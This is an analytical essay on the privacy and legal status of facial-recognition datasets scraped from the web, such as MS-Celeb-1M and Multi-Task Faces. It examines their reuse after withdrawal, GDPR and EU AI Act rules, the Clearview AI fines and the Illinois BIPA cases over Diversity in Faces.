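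How well an image generator can imitate a person's face depends on how many pictures of that person were in its training set. Verma and colleagues estimated how many training images showed each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, generated 1,000 new pictures of each person, and used software to compare the new faces with the real ones. In two versions of Stable Diffusion, recognisable likenesses began at about 234 training images for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In a third version, the thresholds were 369 and 527. Fifteen volunteers rated some of the celebrity pictures, and their judgements agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

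Pictures of the person alone seem to matter most. The politicians had about twice as many of these as the celebrities, which may explain their lower threshold. The training data had 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six, and the generator imitated her poorly.

On these results, imitation is a real risk for stars and a much smaller one for people with a few dozen pictures online. But Verma and colleagues compared different people instead of retraining the generator with more or fewer pictures of the same person, and they did not claim that their thresholds would hold for other models. They also left out fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished generator further on a few pictures of one person. A dataset sorted by name makes those pictures easy to find, but so does an image search, so the dataset probably adds little to the danger for anyone with a public profile.

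### Where Microsoft's faces went

Microsoft's website offered MS-Celeb-1M for "non-commercial research purpose only", and the licence prohibited users from passing on the dataset or anything derived from it. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey traced the dataset through more than 100 research papers. The companies he found using it included Canon, Hitachi, IBM, Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime. Researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to its Central Military Commission, used it in a paper with colleagues affiliated with Microsoft in Asia. Microsoft organised a competition around the dataset in 2017, which the Beijing company OrionStar won.

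A company that publishes a paper has not necessarily broken a non-commercial clause, since companies do basic research too. But Dulhanty and Wong point out that a company cannot easily keep its research findings separate from its products.

Some of these companies sold surveillance systems. *Microsoft Celeb* reports that SenseTime helped the Chinese authorities track Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang until April 2019, and that the company used the dataset in research on software that infers a person's race and nose size. It also describes documents that the research firm IPVM found in 2021 about a Chinese system for tracking foreign journalists. Neusoft and Huawei were building the system, and Huawei had used Microsoft's pictures in a 2018 paper on face recognition.

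The papers show that the people in MS-Celeb-1M unknowingly contributed to research by companies in the surveillance business. None of this proves that their pictures trained a system that police used in the street. SenseTime and Huawei had other data and could probably have built their products without Microsoft's dataset.

Microsoft took down the website in spring 2019, after the Financial Times investigated the dataset. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* quotes a company statement that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that the employee who ran it had left. Microsoft also said it had removed the dataset because the research challenge was over. Microsoft did not mention the people in the pictures or ask anyone to delete copies in either explanation.

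Copies already made continued to circulate after the withdrawal. By 10 June 2019, according to *Microsoft Celeb*, a copy had appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers. People in at least nine countries were redistributing it, and others had downloaded it 44 times. That October, a competition run by Imperial College London and the Chinese group InsightFace offered a 25-gigabyte download of the cropped faces, with prize money from Huawei. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and their project released a smaller version of it.

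Other researchers turned the pictures into new datasets. Racial Faces in the Wild sent faces from MS-Celeb-1M to Megvii's online service and used the service's estimates of race to sort people into four groups of 3,000. Öztürk and Marcel still used that dataset as a benchmark in 2026.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how common such reuse was by examining 946 papers that cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their derivatives. DukeMTMC consists of video of people on Duke University's campus, and its makers withdrew it at about the same time as Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

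| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, after withdrawal | 54 | 73 |
| – of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| – of a derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| – of a network already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |

The sample was about a fifth of the papers Peng and colleagues had collected, so the full collection probably contains about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 and 365 of DukeMTMC. Some of this research must have started before the datasets were withdrawn, and the count leaves out companies' unpublished work.

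Nearly half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 were through networks that someone else had already trained on it. A company that downloads such a network benefits from the pictures without having copies of them. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories that offered these networks. Only three kept Microsoft's non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence.

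Researchers can also lose track of whether a dataset has been withdrawn. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues ran their main tests on MS1MV3, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. They wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the datasets they used had been withdrawn. That may be true of the cleaned version, but Microsoft had taken down the original seven years earlier.

### Whether one person's share is too small to matter

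Defenders of scraping can reply that no individual makes a noticeable difference to a large training set. The journalists in MS-Celeb-1M had about 87 pictures each, out of ten million. If Microsoft had left out one of these journalists, every network trained on the dataset would have worked just as well.

Nobody could attribute anything SenseTime built to a particular journalist's portraits. When Wu and colleagues deleted 2,195 folders from MS1MV2, including those of everyone they had traced to the test, five of the six networks scored the same or slightly better on average across the three tests.

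But the same could be said of each of the other 100,000 people, and their pictures together did make a difference. A bank that takes a penny from every account cannot excuse itself by saying that no customer will miss a penny. Microsoft chose to collect the whole set, so it has to justify the effect of the whole set.

The reply is also weaker for recognition than for tools used on others. During training, the network learns to tell each person apart from everyone else, so some of what it learns is specific to her. Öztürk and Marcel found that this effect fades as the training set grows but had not disappeared at 100,000 people.

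A second reply is that people already recognise a star, so she loses very little if a training set makes software slightly better at identifying her. This seems right for the most famous people, but the many images of them also make them the easiest people for a generator to imitate.

Unlike the film star, a little-known journalist can usually go unrecognized in public, and she may depend on that when she meets a confidential source in a café. Software that can name her from a passer-by's photograph takes that anonymity away. It is less clear how much of this loss comes from the training set. Dulhanty and Wong found a gap of only four points, and everyone they tested came from a dataset of well-known people. They left it to later work to test whether the number of training pictures matters, so their result could overstate or understate the effect on someone with 87 pictures.

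The released dataset may be a greater danger to a journalist than the trained network, because a hostile government could load the dataset's labelled portraits into a search system. Harvey gives no example of this happening. A determined government could also collect the portraits from newspaper websites, but Microsoft's release would have saved it the work.

Some people in the dataset did not complain about any of these effects. Biometric Update quotes Adam Greenfield, the writer who denied being a public person, as saying that the dataset showed "a profound misunderstanding of what privacy is". He did not say that software had misidentified him or that anyone had faked his picture, so no experiment on recognition rates could answer his objection. A locksmith who lets himself into your flat while you are away, looks around and locks up behind him has wronged you even though nothing is missing.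 Likewise, if Microsoft should have asked people before collecting their faces, it wronged them by not asking, however little the software gained from their pictures. The small effects in these studies are a reason to think the wrong less serious, and they would reduce any compensation, but they cannot show that Microsoft was entitled to collect the faces without asking.

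## European law: who made the image public, and for what use

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles information about people to have a lawful reason, so a regulator can find a collection of faces unlawful without showing that it harmed anyone. Fame is not one of the reasons the GDPR lists, though it can strengthen some of them.

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the Union. The GDPR covers organisations based in Europe and some based elsewhere, including those that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe. It clearly applies to a Spanish university that builds a face dataset, but it may not apply to an American university that only publishes one. Datasets older than the GDPR are not exempt, because storing or distributing them today also counts as processing.

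### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A portrait filed under an actor's name qualifies, even if a newspaper has already printed it. Replacing the name with a number changes little, because people can still recognise the face and software can still match it. The GDPR does not protect the dead, which excludes the people on Microsoft's list who were born in the 1840s.

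Biometric data is a narrower category. Article 4(14) defines it as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. A newspaper's picture archive is therefore ordinary personal data, while a face template is normally biometric.

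Article 9 prohibits the processing of several sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies. They include biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, so the purpose matters as well as the technique. The steps in building a dataset come out differently:

| Step | Does Article 9's ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Downloading a captioned portrait | Generally not |
| Finding and cropping the face | Probably not, because a detector finds a face without working out whose it is |
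| Comparing templates to remove wrong faces | Very probably, because the aim is to confirm who is pictured |
| Training a recognition network | Disputed |
| Labelling people by race | Yes, even if nobody computes a template |

Whether Article 9 covers training is disputed, because a laboratory can argue that it wants a network that tells strangers apart and has no interest in identifying the actors it trains on. That is a fair reading of Article 9 for general recognition software, but it doesn't work for MS-Celeb-1M, whose stated purpose was to identify celebrities. It also doesn't cover the cleaning of WebFace260M, which used templates to decide which person each face belonged to.

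### A lawful basis and an exception

Article 6 lists six lawful bases for processing any personal data. The makers of name-list datasets did not ask for consent, and three of the other bases (a contract with the person, a legal obligation and someone's vital interests) are unrelated to face research. A public university may be able to rely on a task that the law has given it. Most other makers would have to rely on legitimate interests.

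The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU, set out what this basis requires in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute over Facebook's use of data from other websites. All three of these conditions must hold:

1. The organisation, or someone else, is pursuing a legitimate interest.
2. It needs the personal data for that interest. It does not need them if it could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less.
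3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence.

Better face recognition would presumably count as a legitimate interest. The second condition is harder to meet, because it depends on whether volunteers or artificial faces could be used instead, and the organisation must prove that its processing is lawful.

A dataset maker whose work falls under Article 9 also needs one of that article's exceptions, which include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and scientific research under a national or European law. The CJEU has ruled that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. A maker who computes templates for everything a search returns may have an exception for the star's own selfies, but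 that exception will not cover the strangers behind her in other pictures.

### Where a public role counts

A person's public role can matter when a regulator or court weighs legitimate interests, because Recital 47 makes people's reasonable expectations relevant. A film star expects strangers to save copies of her publicity portraits, whereas a teacher doesn't expect this of the staff photograph on a school website. But the star's career gives her no reason to expect someone to make a face template from those portraits. Article 6 also gives children particular protection, which should count in favour of a child actor, however famous.

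On this basis, one could probably make a decent case for a small dataset of national politicians that is open only to researchers auditing recognition software. It would be much harder to explain why WebFace260M had to include four million people, most of them little known.

The CJEU has discussed public roles most in cases on search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man wanted Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about his social security debts when people searched for his name. The judges held that his rights generally outweighed the public's interest in finding the notices that way, but that this could change if a person's role in public life gave the public a stronger interest in the information.

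The CJEU applied this reasoning to photographs in *TU and RE v Google* (2022). Two people who ran investment companies objected to articles criticising their business and to thumbnail photos of them in Google's image search. The court required Google to assess the photos separately from the articles, considering how much information they give the public when shown with only the text beside them in the results. This is awkward for dataset makers because a cropped face gives the public hardly any information about the person.

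How well known a person is also matters under the exemption for journalism. Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression. *Buivids* (2019) concerned a Latvian man who filmed police officers in their station and put the video on YouTube. The CJEU said this could count as journalism if his sole aim was to inform the public. It listed much the same factors as the European Court of Human Rights uses, including how well known the person affected is. The reporter looking for politicians at a lobbyist's parties has a good claim to the exemption. A laboratory might call its dataset academic expression, but it is not using the dataset to say anything about the people in it.

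The research exception does not depend on fame. Article 9 permits research on sensitive data where a European or national law provides for it, with safeguards under Article 89. Recital 159 defines research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, so companies may qualify too. National laws differ. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers process sensitive data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned, but they may publish personal data only with consent or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary events. A historian could use that last exception to publish photographs of a chancellor, but a computer scientist would find it much harder to use for releasing 2,000 actors' faces for download, even if training on them privately was lawful.

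### "Manifestly made public"

Article 9(2)(e), which covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", seems to be the exception that best fits famous people. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU gave more weight to "by the data subject" than to "public", the word dataset makers tend to focus on.

Facebook had been collecting records of its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts. Some of those visits could reveal a person's health, politics or sexual orientation. The judges held that people do not make such facts public merely by visiting a site. Entering information or clicking a "Like" button makes the facts public only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see that activity, for example through privacy settings they understood.

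Their reasoning applies well beyond Facebook. They read the exception strictly because it removes a protection, and asked whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. They also held that the exception covers only data that people make public about themselves.

A selfie that an actor posts on an account anyone can view passes this test. If a photographer catches her on a beach and sells the picture, it fails because he made it public, however famous she is. The picture of Steve Jobs at high school that Microsoft's researchers printed also fails, unless Jobs released it.

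Red-carpet photographs are more difficult because the actor poses for them and wants newspapers to print them, but an agency takes and publishes them. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), usually known as *Schrems v. Meta*, helps dataset makers somewhat. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned that he was gay while criticising Facebook's handling of personal data at a public panel discussion in Vienna. The organisers streamed the discussion, and a recording later appeared as a podcast and on the European Commission's YouTube channel. The judges thought that Schrems might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public, but left the Austrian Supreme Court to decide.

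Schrems did not publish the recording, so a person can apparently satisfy the exception by knowingly addressing the public in a recording that someone else publishes. By analogy, an actor who poses for fifty photographers may also have made her appearance public. The argument is reasonable, although posing for press pictures is less explicit than announcing a fact about oneself.

The second part of the ruling is worse for dataset makers. The CJEU held that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation public, this would not by itself allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation, such as records from partner websites, to choose advertisements for him.

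A face template probably counts as other data in this sense, because Article 4(14) treats biometric data as the result of technical processing, and the actor never published that result. A dataset maker could argue that the template contains nothing new, since software computes it from the photograph that the actor made public, whereas the records in *Schrems* came from elsewhere. No ruling has settled the point for photographs. Even if the exception applies, it lifts only the ban in Article 9. The maker still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and must limit both the data and their uses to what the stated purpose requires. The maker must also inform the people pictured, who have a right to object.

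### The Multi-Task Faces dataset

Dataset makers rarely set out a legal argument for using famous faces, but a Spanish team, Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), did so in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*. They described their collection as legally and ethically compliant, and wanted it to be a lasting replacement for datasets that had disappeared from the web for privacy reasons.

The team chose 640 celebrities from lists on IMDb, 160 from each of four racial groups. There were equal numbers of men and women, and of people above and below 50. For each name they searched Bing, using its filter for pictures in the public domain or under Creative Commons licences that allow sharing, modification and commercial use. (Creative Commons publishes standard licences through which copyright holders let others reuse their work.) This produced 204,712 images, from which software cropped 132,816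 faces. Three people then checked the faces by hand and kept 5,246 pictures of 240 celebrities. The team released both the full set and the checked one.

Their legal reasoning runs as follows:

1. Pictures of faces are personal data, and they fall under Article 9 because they can identify people and contain information about their ethnic origin and biometric features.
2. Article 9 allows the processing of data that the data subject has manifestly made public.
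3. People who release pictures into the public domain, or under a licence to share and modify them, have chosen to make them public without restriction.
4. A dataset limited to such pictures of well-known people is therefore lawful.

Haffar and colleagues also argued that using images of celebrities avoids disclosing anyone's identity, since the public already knows who they are. They noted that the ethical and legal board of SoBigData++, the EU-funded research project behind the work, had approved the dataset.

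The argument fails at its third step, which treats the licence on a photograph as the choice of the person in it. Copyright normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer. If a fan takes a picture of an actor at a festival and uploads it under a Creative Commons licence, the fan has made it public. The current version of those licences does not license privacy or publicity rights, and the licensor waives only his own. Some pictures, such as those that American federal employees take as part of their jobs, are in the public domain without anyone having chosen it.

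Haffar and colleagues attributed the uneven number of pictures per person partly to "individual choices made by celebrities regarding copyright permissions". They also said the checked set was racially imbalanced because celebrities from some regions share images under free licences more often than others do. The numbers more likely reflect where photographers who use free licences work. In their acknowledgements, they thanked "the owners of the images" for making the pictures available, but the celebrities probably don't own most of them.

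Some of the pictures may well be selfies that the stars licensed themselves, and for those the reasoning is sound as far as Article 9(2)(e) goes. The dataset includes a file of the original web addresses, so someone could check a random sample to see how common such selfies are. Until then, the licences show only that the copyright holders agreed. The pictures that best satisfy copyright law are often by amateurs who give their work away. A filter for free licences will tend to find these and miss the pictures that best satisfy the exception, which are on the stars' own accounts and usually have no free licence.

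Haffar and colleagues report that the search also returned crowds of fans and celebrities' spouses, children and co-workers. Human checkers removed these faces from the smaller set, but nobody checked the face detector's output for the larger one. Under *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt*, the exception would not cover a fan in the background even if the star had posted the picture herself.

The team also sorted the pictures into folders by race. A racial label is sensitive data whether or not a cropped photograph is biometric, and the celebrities did not publish the labels. Even if an exception to Article 9 applied, the team would need a lawful basis under Article 6, and it did not identify one. The obvious basis would be legitimate interests, but the team would have to show that the work required these pictures and that the celebrities' interests did not outweigh its own.

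The evidence of ethical approval is contradictory. D4Science's catalogue record for the collection, *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) dataset*, has "No" beside both ethics committee approval and data protection impact assessment, but "Yes" beside the statement that the data subjects manifestly made the data public. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a form completed before the board met, or a distinction between the project's board and a university ethics committee. A board can judge whether researchers have acted carefully, but its approval is not one of the lawful bases in Article 6 or the exceptions in Article 9.

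Haffar and colleagues were nonetheless more careful than most of their predecessors. Unlike MS-Celeb-1M, they kept to 640 adults, respected copyright and looked for a legal ground before publishing. But they were mistaken to ask whether the public could lawfully reuse the photograph, because the exception depends on whether the person in it made it public.

### What regulators said about Clearview AI

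European regulators have addressed the argument from public availability most directly in their cases against the face-search company Clearview AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists fines of €20 million from the Italian authority in February 2022, €20 million from the French authority in October 2022, and €30 million from the Dutch authority in September 2024. The regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, breached Article 9, and failed to respect people's rights to see and erase their data. The Italian authority also found that Clearview violated the principle of purpose limitation, which restricts organisations from using data collected for one purpose for another.

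The French regulator found Clearview in breach even though the company had taken only pictures that anyone could see. It reasoned that people whose photographs appear on websites and social media do not reasonably expect a company to put them into a face search for the police. That reasoning also applies to famous people, because the attention they expect is from fans and reporters. None of the breaches the Future of Privacy Forum describes depended on whether the person pictured was well known.

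These decisions are weaker evidence about training sets. Clearview built a tool for looking people up, and the regulators were troubled in large part because its customers could identify a stranger from a snapshot. A university that trains a network and keeps the pictures to itself does not give anyone that ability. It could fairly argue that its balance of interests is different, but it still could not claim that the pictures were free to use because they were online.

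British courts have so far mainly considered whether the law applies to Clearview at all. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview's activities were outside the scope of British data protection law, but the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the Upper Tribunal confirmed the regulator's jurisdiction but sent back the question of whether the findings and the fine should stand.

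Clearview then obtained permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The Upper Tribunal's judgment helps clarify whether British law applies to a foreign company, at least when its service monitors people's behaviour. The tribunal did not decide whether scraping public photographs is lawful.

### The ban on untargeted scraping

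The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a prohibition that has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), four conditions must all be met:

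1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. The means of filling the database is an AI tool for untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from security cameras.

The European Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the CJEU has final authority to interpret the Act. The guidelines describe untargeted scraping as collecting as much as possible without focusing on a given person or group. Scraping is targeted if someone instructs the tool to collect only pictures of specific individuals or a predefined group. The Commission's examples are searching for one criminal and identifying a group of victims.

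On a literal reading, scraping from a list of a million names is targeted, because each entry is a specific individual and the list exists before the search begins. The ban would surely not cover PubFig's 200 celebrities and politicians or the 640 people in Multi-Task Faces.

There is a good argument, however, that scraping from the largest lists of names counts as untargeted. The Commission warns against evading the ban by building a database in stages, one group at a time, if the result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping. WebFace260M involved hardly any selection in the ordinary sense, and a collection that grows by a few million names every few years would begin to resemble one with no list. A search by name also returns images of other people, whereas the guidelines describe targeted scraping as collecting "only" the intended ones. If a system combines targeted and untargeted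 searches, the untargeted part remains prohibited.

However, even four million people are a small fraction of those with pictures online, and a stranger photographed in the street would probably not be among them. A regulator would have a reasonable but uncertain case against a new dataset like WebFace260M. Still, it would be odd if a dataset maker could escape the ban by adding more names of little-known people, since each one weakens the public-figure justification.

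The third condition also lets makers avoid the ban by scraping without an AI system. An ordinary program can send names to a search engine and save the results. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which may protect a university's tools but not a company's product.

The guidelines are ambiguous about training sets. They exclude from the ban any face database used to train or test AI models "where the persons are not identified". This plainly covers unlabelled faces. A name-list dataset has a folder for each person, so the people in it are identified in the most obvious sense. Perhaps the Commission meant only that the database is not being used to identify anyone, in which case a named training set is safe while it is used only to train or test models. But the guidelines also say that recognition need not be a database's sole purpose,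 and that it is enough if someone *can* use it that way. Anyone with a trained network could use a set of labelled portraits for recognition. The safest course for a maker who wants to rely on the exclusion is to remove the names and restrict access, although training still requires labels showing which pictures are of the same person.

The Commission also excludes systems that harvest faces to build models that generate pictures of fictitious people, because these systems do not lead to the recognition of real people. That reason does not entirely apply to the image generators Verma and colleagues tested, which could also imitate real celebrities.

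Scraping that falls outside Article 5(1)(e) can still be unlawful under the GDPR. The Commission considers that scraping within the article's scope has no lawful basis under the GDPR. The ban does not cover databases from before February 2025 that nobody expands through new untargeted scraping, but their owners must still comply with data protection law.

### Amendments in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but has so far only proposed changes to the GDPR. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It keeps the earlier prohibitions in Article 5 and adds two that apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). While lawmakers were still negotiating, the Future of Privacy Forum expected a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Such a ban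 would help celebrities whose faces people misuse, but it would not restrict the collection of training sets.

A less noticeable change may help some researchers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing certain data to detect bias. The original provision let developers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data, such as people's race, for this purpose only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Such a rule could help an auditor check whether recognition software fails more often on dark-skinned faces, but it does not treat famous people differently from anyone else.

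The GDPR proposals come from the same package, which the European Commission published in November 2025. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that companies could, under certain conditions, rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that data without names would not count as personal for an organisation that could not work out who the data were about. European data protection authorities objected that this went further than the CJEU's case law and might encourage organisations to look for loopholes, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. France and Poland welcomed the removal of the new definition from the draft in their March comments, which are collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

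The proposed rule on legitimate interests would make Article 6 easier to satisfy for anyone training a model on pictures from the web, but it would not lift the ban in Article 9. The Commission proposed a separate exception to that ban for sensitive data that remain in training material despite efforts to keep them out. That exception would not cover someone who scrapes faces to compute templates, because they collect biometric data on purpose.

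## The law in the United States and elsewhere on faces found online

American rules on face templates come mainly from the states. Illinois and Texas regulate templates directly, while California covers them in a broader privacy law. None of the three states exempts public figures as such. Their laws differ on pictures already online, so a company may need an actor's consent in one state but not another.

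### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and any "scan of hand or face geometry". A private company or individual who wants to collect one of these, or obtain it in any other way, must first do three things:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
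2. tell her in writing why, and for how long;
3. get a written release from her, which can be an electronic signature.

A legally authorised representative can sign for someone else, as a parent presumably would for a child actor. Whoever holds the data must publish a schedule for destroying it and may not sell or otherwise profit from it. Sharing the data usually requires consent to the disclosure. An actor who agreed to let a laboratory compute her template would not have consented to its posting the template for download.

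BIPA expressly excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, so it doesn't require anyone to get an actor's consent before saving press pictures of her. Its duties begin when software measures her face. The GDPR draws a similar line between photographs and biometric data.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, has no exception for public figures, for pictures that are already public, or for scientific research in general. In their findings, legislators mentioned finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and worried that people cannot replace compromised biometric data as they can a social security number. That concern applies equally to film stars, and judges have been unwilling to add exceptions that the legislators left out, though a dataset maker could still argue that the law was never meant to cover portraits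 of stars.

BIPA's exceptions depend on who is collecting the data. The law does not apply to government agencies, to contractors while they work for state and local agencies, or to financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. Several federal judges have applied the last exception to private universities because they lend money to students. A laboratory at such a university may therefore be free to compute templates of actors' faces, regardless of whether the work is research or the actors are famous.

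Under BIPA, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for her actual losses if they are greater. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeated collection of the same person's data by the same method has counted as one violation. Suppose a company computes templates for 300 people protected by BIPA and has 87 pictures of each, the average for the journalists in Microsoft's dataset. If each picture counted as a separate negligent violation, the company would owe $26.1 million, but under the amendment it would owe $300,000. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied the amendment retroactively, and that experts expect settlements to shrink.

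The amendment gives less protection to people who share the data, because it treats repeated disclosures as one violation only when they go to the same recipient. If the same company sent its templates to 50 laboratories, it might still owe $1,000 per person for each laboratory, or $15 million in total. Most makers of celebrity datasets released pictures or links, so this rule would apply to them only if they also released templates or measurements of the faces.

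### The suits over Diversity in Faces

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, published a collection of about 100 million photographs that people had uploaded to the site. IBM researchers took one million of them, measured the faces in ten ways, including the distances between features, symmetry and skin colour, and released the measurements as a dataset called Diversity in Faces. They wanted to help others correct software that worked worse on women and people with darker skin, and they gave the dataset free to researchers who promised not to identify anyone or use it commercially.

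Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that they said had obtained the dataset. It contained 61 of the nearly 19,000 public photographs Vance had put on Flickr and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. Janecyk liked to photograph strangers on the streets of Chicago, so most of the people in his pictures had not published the images themselves.

In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021), Microsoft asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that BIPA excludes photographs and therefore scans made from them. Judge James Robart disagreed. BIPA regulates "biometric identifiers" and "biometric information" based on them, but only the definition of biometric information leaves out material derived from excluded items such as photographs. A scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier, whether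 it comes from a living face or a photograph. Robart noted that every court to consider Microsoft's argument had rejected it.

Microsoft also argued that it merely possessed data that somebody else had collected. Robart replied that a company that applies for a dataset and downloads it has obtained the data, and that BIPA does not require the data to come directly from the person. IBM's failure to ask for consent would therefore not excuse anyone who reuses a face dataset with measurements attached from asking for it. Vance and Janecyk had made their photographs public themselves, but Robart did not treat that as consent.

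At that stage Robart had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of the facts was true. The evidence turned out to favour Microsoft, and in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) he ruled for the company because BIPA applies only to events that happen "primarily and substantially in Illinois". A contractor had downloaded the dataset in Washington State, and an intern had downloaded it in New York. Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments at a data centre in Chicago, but Robart thought this connection too slight, and the rule at issue concerned obtaining data, not storing it. It wasn't enough that the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had taken and uploaded their pictures there.

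The plaintiffs also claimed that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, but they could not show that it had gained anything. The contractor wanted pictures that looked like passport photographs and found these unsuitable. The intern needed several pictures of each person facing the camera, which Diversity in Faces did not have. (A dataset of film stars would have suited her much better.)

Amazon won a parallel case before the same judge on the same day, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the parties agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst. Google also won on the ground that BIPA doesn't reach outside Illinois. It won before any evidence was exchanged, which Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal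 provides key lessons* describes as rare.

IBM was the natural defendant because its researchers had measured the faces. In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the plaintiffs accused IBM of collecting biometric data without written releases and of publishing no schedule for destroying it. The judge thought it was too early to dismiss the case based on where IBM had acted. But the team had worked in New York State and used servers there, so if the case had continued, IBM might well have won on the same ground as Microsoft did.

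None of these courts held that a company may scan faces because the pictures are public. The successful defendants won largely because of geography. BIPA probably would not apply either to a team in Oxford or Madrid that scrapes pictures of a Chicago actor and computes her face template in its own country, and a Los Angeles actor with no connection to Illinois would be very unlikely to succeed with a BIPA claim. A company that does the same work in Chicago could not rely on that defence.

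### Clearview's free-speech defence

The geographical argument was harder for Clearview AI to make because it had customers in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups sued it in an Illinois state court in May 2020. According to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, Clearview argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, that BIPA does not regulate conduct outside Illinois, that BIPA does not cover photographs, and that the First Amendment protected its work.

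Of the arguments these defendants made, the free-speech argument comes closest to the public-figure justification, because it relies on the pictures being open to everyone. Daily Dot's *Judge denies Clearview AI motion to dismiss ACLU lawsuit* (2021) reports that Clearview described its app as "protected speech under the First Amendment" and pointed out that the photographs were public. The argument is that if a company may look at a public photograph and tell others what it sees, a state should not be able to stop it from measuring the face.

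Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted part of this argument in August 2021. According to EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief against Clearview, she held that making face templates "involves expression and its predicates", meaning expression and the steps that come before it, such as gathering information. Clearview was therefore entitled to some constitutional protection, and the judge had to decide how much.

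The judge applied intermediate scrutiny, a test under which a law that incidentally burdens speech is valid if it serves an important public interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. Law Street Media's *Judge*, a news report on the ruling, explains that she chose this test because BIPA's exceptions did not seem to favour any viewpoint. She found that Illinois had good reason to protect people's privacy and security, and that requiring consent was not excessive, since Clearview could still use the faces of people who agreed. When Clearview complained about the damage to its business, she answered that it had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal in every state.

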